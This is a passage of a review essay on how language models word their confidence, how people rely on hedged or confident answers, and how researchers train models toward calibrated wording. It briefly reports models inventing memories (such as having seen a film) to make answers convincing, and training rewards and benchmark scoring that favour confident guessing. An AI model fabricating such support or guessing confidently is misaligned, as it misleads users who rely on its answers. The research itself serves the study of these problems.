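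The overconfidence rate also combines two problems: a model may often be wrong, and it may use confident words when it is no more likely to be right. The smallest Llama model got 23% of the German questions right, which is no better than guessing. Its German answers with a strengthener were wrong 77% of the time, the same rate as its German answers overall, so the strengtheners didn't mark answers that were more likely to be right. GPT-4o's strengtheners were more informative in English, where about 19% of its answers were wrong overall, compared with 11% of those with a strengthener.

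Multiplying the reliance rate by the error rate gives only a limited estimate of harm. The reliance figures come from geography trivia and the error rates from exam questions, and the subject experiment in *REL-A.I.* had already shown that people rely on the same marker differently in different fields. The calculation also assumes that people are as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one. This had to be true in the game, which hid the answers, but people who can read an answer will sometimes notice that it is wrong.

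Rathi and colleagues argue that the extra hedging in Japanese doesn't protect users, because the same bilingual people were more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese than in English. That difference in reliance is a real finding, and a reason not to assume that a translated hedge will work the same way. But the overreliance risk can't be used to show that the greater reliance cancels out the extra hedging, because it includes only strengtheners and, more importantly, omits how often they occur.

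Multiplying each language's rate by its share of strengtheners gives a rough correction. In English, 42% of 7.47% is about 3.1 wrong answers accepted per 100 answers of any kind, and the German figure is 5.1. In Japanese, strengtheners make up at most 41% of the markers, so the figure is at most 4.8, and it is lower than the English one if their share is under about 27%. A full comparison would also include wrong answers that people accept despite a hedge, which would raise the Japanese total.

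### When people can read the answer and check it

Two studies by other groups showed participants the model's answers. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that few laypeople could answer from memory. Most participants saw answers from a fictional search engine, adapted from Microsoft's Copilot, with links to sources. Half of these answers were wrong. Participants could also use any other resource.

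The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group saw AI replies that expressed no doubt. In two others, half of the replies began by expressing doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems…"). The fourth group had no AI.

| Group | Agreed with the system's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No doubt expressed | 80.9% | 63.9% |
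| First-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Compared with no doubt, first-person doubt ("I'm not sure") significantly lowered people's agreement with the system and raised their accuracy, while impersonal doubt ("It's not clear") had no significant effect on either. The two groups did not differ significantly from each other on either measure, so these results don't show that first-person doubt works better. Within each group, people agreed less with replies that expressed doubt than with replies that didn't, and the drop was larger for impersonal doubt (from 84.7% to 70.9%) than for first-person doubt (from 79.5% to 73.4%). The clearest difference between the two groups was that people who saw first-person doubt were less inclined to use the system again.

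The gain in accuracy is surprising because the system was as likely to express doubt about a right answer as about a wrong one. The doubt helped because it made people check the answers. When the system expressed doubt in the first person, 34% of participants said they had based their answer partly on their own internet search, compared with 23% otherwise.

Uninformative doubt can help only when a system is often wrong. In an exploratory analysis, first-person doubt raised people's accuracy by 8.4 points when the system was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when the system was right. If *a* is the system's accuracy, doubt helps on average when

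$$8.4\,(1-a) > 3.0\,a$$

which means when *a* is below about 74%. The estimates are noisy, and the researchers did not make this calculation, but it suggests that doubt scattered over the answers of a much better system would do harm. Such a system would have to express doubt selectively, which is the case for calibration. Gains in accuracy are not universal, either: *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier findings in which hedging made people less confident and less accepting without making them more accurate.

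Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, studied how much of a model's uncertainty readers perceive. Their 301 participants read explanations by GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the probability that the model's answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence.

One of their measures is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer receives a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect discrimination. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people reading the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60. People also generally overestimated how often the models were right on multiple-choice questions. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right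 answers from wrong ones.

In a second set of experiments, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". To simulate a linguistically calibrated model, the researchers kept only the judgments where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. Among these judgments, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right from wrong answers.

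However, participants' decisions did not improve. On the multiple-choice questions, their own answers were no more accurate when the wording fitted. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Most of them lacked the knowledge to find a better answer, whereas people in the medical study could search. Together, the two studies suggest that expressing doubt honestly improves decisions only if the reader can act on it.

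How people use a model's answer depends partly on what is shown with it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, but that people relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or its explanation was inconsistent. In the large experiment reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often without helping them detect errors. A more structured display that showed uncertainty about relations led people to click fewer links and search the web less. They may have treated the AI's account of its uncertainty as a substitute for checking.

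### From trivia games to ordinary use

Zhou and colleagues hid the answers so that players had to go by markers such as "I think it's…". Real users can also read the answer, judge whether it sounds plausible and ask a follow-up question, and they often care about the result. The researchers argue that a game gives people a reason to pay attention. They acknowledge that they studied only single exchanges, with participants in the United States and closed questions in English, and they propose extending the method to longer conversations, other cultures and spoken replies.

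That reply doesn't address the hidden answers, which may matter more. In the first Marvin game, reliance was 76 points lower for weakened answers than for plain statements. In the medical study, where people read a full reply with links, expressing doubt reduced the share who said they had used the AI's answer by only about 16 points. The tasks differ in many other ways, which may explain part of the gap. But the game probably exaggerates how strongly wording affects people who have any other information. It is better for comparing two versions of a model than for predicting how many users will accept a wrong answer.

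Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that the usual measures of reliance fit language models poorly. These measures come from systems that recommend one option, which a person accepts or rejects. A long conversation may have no single moment of decision. A person may take a model's argument and reject its conclusion, or accept the topic of a paragraph and doubt one fact in it. For advice about a career or a relationship, there may be no correct answer to compare it with.

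They propose measuring how much of an output people adopt, along with evidence such as clicks on sources and follow-up questions, and judging reliance by outcomes. By their definition, a person overrelies if they rely on the model and don't achieve what they wanted. This definition works for tasks with no answer key, but it doesn't distinguish bad decisions from bad luck. Someone who relies on a source that is right 99% of the time and encounters one of its rare errors has overrelied by this definition, even if checking would have been a waste of time. A fair measure would also have to account for what the person could have known and how much effort checking would have taken.

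Ibrahim and colleagues respond to the objection that there is little evidence of widespread overreliance by arguing that this is partly because good measures don't exist. That is a fair reason to build the measures, but it isn't evidence that the problem is common. They also used language models to label 1,339 reported AI incidents and found that overreliance was involved in a sustained share of them over the past decade. Incident reports leave out the times when relying on AI went well, so they can't show how often it goes wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues respond more persuasively to people who expect better models to solve the problem, arguing that errors become harder to spot as they become rarer and more convincing.

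Records of real conversations would avoid the artificiality of a game, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that they show what users say next and mostly leave out what users believe and decide. A user who stops writing after a confident answer may have accepted it, checked it elsewhere or given up.

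## 2024–2026: training models to state uncertainty honestly

Zhou's studies measure how models word their confidence and how people respond. Since 2024, other researchers have tried to train models to word it better, though their goals differ. Wording is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, and faithful if it matches the model's internal confidence. A model is honest if it asserts only what it holds true.

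Suppose a model has learned some medical myths in training, is internally 95% confident in each, and introduces each with "I'm almost certain". Its wording is faithful and honest but badly calibrated, because the myths are false. A model that says "I'm 60% sure" with every answer and gets 60% of its answers right is calibrated, but it is unfaithful if it is internally close to certain of some answers and guessing at others.

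A model's wording can be a good guide to whether its answer is right and still be dishonest. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) found in *LACIE* that models often support an answer with an invented memory, such as having seen a film in the theatre. If a model did this only when its answer was right, the memory would be a reliable sign of accuracy even though it was false.

Zhou's papers pursue calibration. Honesty comes in mainly through the 2023 warning about unverified attributions such as "Wikipedia says".

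Researchers can measure faithfulness without knowing the right answers. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) compares how decisive the wording of each claim is with how confident the model is in it, both on a scale from 0 to 1. For a response with *n* claims:

$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl|\text{decisiveness}_i - \text{confidence}_i\bigr|$$

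If a model states one claim flatly (decisiveness 1) with an internal confidence of 0.6 and hedges another (decisiveness 0.5) with an internal confidence of 0.9, its response scores 1 − (0.4 + 0.4)/2 = 0.6. The score penalizes needless hedging as much as missing hedging. But a model that states a myth flatly and with full internal confidence scores a perfect 1, so calibration matters more than this score to someone deciding whether to rely on an answer.

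### Training on a listener's reaction

LACIE trains a model on whether a listener would believe its answer:

1. A language model, the speaker, writes ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions and expresses its confidence in words.
2. A program deletes the answer itself from each response, so that a second model, the listener, has to judge by the wording.
3. The listener gives a probability of accepting the answer. Anything above the median, 0.66, counts as acceptance.
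4. The researchers rank the responses to each question. Right answers that the listener accepted and wrong ones that it rejected share first place. Right answers that it rejected come next, and wrong answers that it accepted come last.
5. They train the speaker on about 14,000 pairs of responses, making the better one in each pair more likely.

Five people then judged trivia answers from Mistral-7B, a small open model, before and after this training. On questions they couldn't answer themselves, they accepted 32 wrong answers from the original model and 17 from the trained one. They accepted about as many right answers from each (31 and 30). The published counts imply that they accepted 76% of the wrong answers before training and 41% after.

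Five people is a very small sample, and some of the gain may have come from the model answering fewer questions. In the automatic tests, the share of questions it left unanswered rose from about 1% to 25%. Abstaining made sense, because the original model was much less accurate on those questions, but it is a different skill from choosing the right words.

The method also rewards anything that makes a right answer more convincing, which could include an invented memory. The trained model once justified its answer about the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor with "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues concede that users may find this tone annoying.

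### Training on a reader's forecasts

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) deals with whole paragraphs, where each sentence may deserve a different level of confidence. The team, which included *Navigating the Grey Area* co-author Tatsunori Hashimoto, calls a model linguistically calibrated if its text lets readers make calibrated forecasts. For example, when doctors read a model's case notes and give a diagnosis a 60% chance, they should be right about 60% of the time.

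The researchers first had Meta's Llama 2 7B write many paragraphs on the same topic. Another model merged these into one paragraph that expressed confidence in each claim based on how often it appeared. Training on these merged paragraphs taught Llama to write sentences like "I estimate a 30% chance of...".

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, Llama wrote a paragraph on the subject of a trivia question, and a reader model used the paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the right answer. This reward is −0.11 for 90%, −0.69 for 50% and −2.30 for 10%, so a paragraph that confidently points to the wrong answer receives a much lower reward than one that leaves several options open.

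Human and simulated readers made clearly better calibrated forecasts from this text than from that of a Llama model trained only to be factual, and they were at least as accurate. With simulated readers, the gain carried over to science and biomedical questions. It also carried over to biographies, which the model had not been trained to write, although Band and colleagues attribute some of the accuracy there to less precise claims, which are easier to get right.

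The text can also be tiring to read. One sample paragraph about the Formula One designer Rory Byrne contains the figures 75%, 50% and 90% and the phrases "I believe", "I am uncertain" and "I am certain".

### Adding calibration to the reward for being right

Developers usually train reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 as well, and subtracted its squared error:

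$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

*c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer at 80% confidence scores 1 − 0.04 = 0.96, and a wrong one scores 0 − 0.64 = −0.64.

If an answer has an 80% chance of being right, a model scores 0.64 on average by stating 80%, 0.60 by stating 100% and 0.55 by stating 50%. In general, it scores highest by stating the true probability *p*, which gives an average score of *p*². Since *p*² grows with *p*, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

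Some other penalties would break this second property. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would score at most 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model would score higher, at zero, by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on questions that often had some of the evidence removed. Calibration error was 0.03 with their method and 0.37 with ordinary training, while accuracy was almost the same (62.1% and 63.0%). On six other sets of questions, the average error was 0.21 with their method and 0.46 with ordinary training. The improvement in calibration therefore transfers only partly, and 0.21 is still a large gap between confidence and accuracy. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the same reward to confidence that a model expresses during its reasoning.

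This method produces a number, such as 0.8. To achieve what Zhou wants, a developer would still have to put that number into words that people treat as 80%, or show people the number and test what they do with it.

### Two explanations for confident answers

Zhou and colleagues attribute models' confident wording to RLHF and to people's bias against expressions of doubt. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, blame the way the field tests its models.

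Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring benchmarks rewards guessing. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, then a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* on average. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know". They looked at ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth could give partial credit. Developers choose among models by such scores, so they end up favoring models that guess.

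They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, or three points at a threshold of 75%. By the same arithmetic as in the Marvin game, answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above *t*, but here the model decides whether to take the risk.

A later experiment shows how accuracy scores can discourage a safer model. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) had four models answer each question twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. This lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 71% to 61%, but raised its score from 0.43 to 0.52 with one point deducted for each error. When the question stated the scoring rule, the double check improved the scores of all four models, with or without a penalty for errors.

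The experiment confirms that the incentive exists, but it doesn't show how much of today's guessing the incentive causes. To find out, someone would have to change the scoring during a model's development and measure how its guessing changes.

The argument is also better at explaining why models answer than why they sound sure. A grader who checks only the answer gives "Maybe it's Lima" and "It's certainly Lima" the same mark, so accuracy scores have little effect on wording. Zhou's explanation is stronger here, because human raters do react to wording. But human preference can't be the whole cause either. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, ordinary training, which rewarded only right answers and used no human raters, still raised the calibration error on unfamiliar questions from 0.40 to 0.46.

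The two explanations are compatible, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes both pressures, but they need different remedies. If developers changed only the benchmarks, models would probably say "I don't know" more often but might still word their remaining answers too confidently. Correcting only the preference data might make models hedge more, but they would still lose points on benchmarks for abstaining.

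### How recent models behave

The published scores of the four models, all from 2025, also show how often each one abstained when it had not been told the scoring rule. The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each error loses one point, so the score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. Subtracting the score from the accuracy gives the share of wrong answers, and the model abstained on the questions it got neither right nor wrong.

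| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% |

Claude Opus 4.5 has the lowest accuracy but ranks second when a point is deducted for each error. The researchers used default settings and did not intend a controlled comparison. They also told the models that they would lose three or nine points per error. Without the double check, all four models then scored below zero, which is worse than if they had answered nothing.

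OpenAI's guidance doesn't settle when a model should abstain. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues shorten this to right answer, no answer and wrong answer, and call the ranking vague. Leaving hedges aside, suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0 and no answer scores *u*, somewhere in between. A model should then answer when its chance of being right exceeds *u*, but *u* could be 5% or 95% under this ranking.

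The most direct recent evidence on unprompted wording comes from open-weight models. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested five such models on 142 factual questions in May 2026. They asked each question in full and again without a key detail, so a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

When a question was missing a detail, the models asked for it or declined to answer 34% of the time. Otherwise they guessed, and 52% of those answers were wrong, compared with 39% for the complete questions. The models mentioned the missing detail or said what they had assumed in only about 6% of their answers to incomplete questions.

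Across both versions, 75% of wrong answers had no hedge. The models hedged the other 25%, but also 11% of their right answers, so a hedge was a weak sign that an answer was wrong. Models differed widely, even within one family. Google's Gemma 3 27B gave 81% of its wrong answers without a hedge, compared with 61% for the newer Gemma 4 31B.

Based on the reported rates, the five models hedged about 17% of their answers overall. The chatbots of 2023 used weakeners in 2% of their answers to bare questions. Hedging may have become more common, but the two studies used different questions and coding rules. Sadi and colleagues also told the models to be concise, which may have discouraged hedging.

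If a model wrote "perhaps" whenever it was 90% confident, its usage would be unusual but consistent, and users could in principle learn what it meant. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models for this consistency on 11 sets of questions. They told the models to use markers when uncertain, and estimated internal confidence by sampling more responses to the same question and counting how many contradicted the original claim.

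For each phrase, they used the average confidence behind it on some questions to predict the confidence behind it on others. For GPT-5, the average error was 0.11 within one set of questions and 0.26 across sets, so the meaning of its phrases shifted with the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors were only 0.08 and 0.12, but these overstate its consistency because the confidence behind its phrases differed very little from one phrase to another, which made it easy to predict.

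Qwen3-32B's markers fell in much the same order of confidence from one set of questions to another, with an average correlation of 0.88. Without plain statements, which Liu and Cohan had counted as a marker, the correlation fell to 0.27. For this model at least, the presence of a hedge was a fairly consistent sign of confidence level, but the choice between "probably" and "I think" was much less consistent.

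### Are words the right tool?

If a model hedges every answer, users can't tell good answers from bad ones. Zhou and colleagues argue that models should therefore use plain statements when they have good reason to be confident. In the LACIE experiment, people accepted far fewer wrong answers and about as many right ones from the trained model, which is some evidence that training can achieve this.

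People also interpret the same phrase differently from one another. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), Belem, Kelly and colleagues showed 94 people sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked how likely Sonia thought rain was. The most common estimates rose steadily from the weakest phrase to the strongest. Earlier studies had found the same pattern, along with considerable variation between individuals.

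Agreement across a population about what a hedge means is enough for a developer who wants to reduce mistakes among millions of users, but it is less helpful to a single patient who takes "likely" to mean 95%. Zhou and colleagues' warning against heavy use of moderate markers, which people interpret differently, partly addresses this problem. Using fewer of them sacrifices some precision, but the loss may be small if models can't distinguish between their own hedges.

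Differences in interpretation also affect training, because LACIE and the method of Band and colleagues both use models as stand-ins for human readers. Belem and colleagues found that seven of ten models interpreted uncertainty phrases much as people do, but that the models' own beliefs influenced their interpretations more than people's beliefs did. When they asked ChatGPT for headlines about two findings that scientists called "probable", it wrote "Conclude" for human-caused climate change and "Suggests Possible Link" for vaccines and autism. A stand-in reader with this bias could reward a paragraph for agreeing with what it already believes. LACIE deletes the answer, which is a sensible precaution.

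Numbers are more precise than words, and the participants in Dhuliawala and colleagues' experiment used percentages well when the percentages were calibrated. But people generally prefer to express uncertainty in words, and Liu and Cohan cite earlier studies in which verbal confidence helped people judge a model's credibility better than numbers did. Numbers can also sound absurd, as in Kalai and colleagues' example, "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th." For a nurse who needs 95% certainty before acting, a percentage still seems better than "I'm fairly confident", provided someone has checked that the model's percentages are calibrated on that kind of question.

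Sources let people check a claim without trusting the model's estimate of its own accuracy, but they help only if the model consulted them and the user opens them. In the medical study by Kim, Liao and colleagues, people were more likely to do their own searches when the AI expressed doubt in the first person, even though its replies included links.
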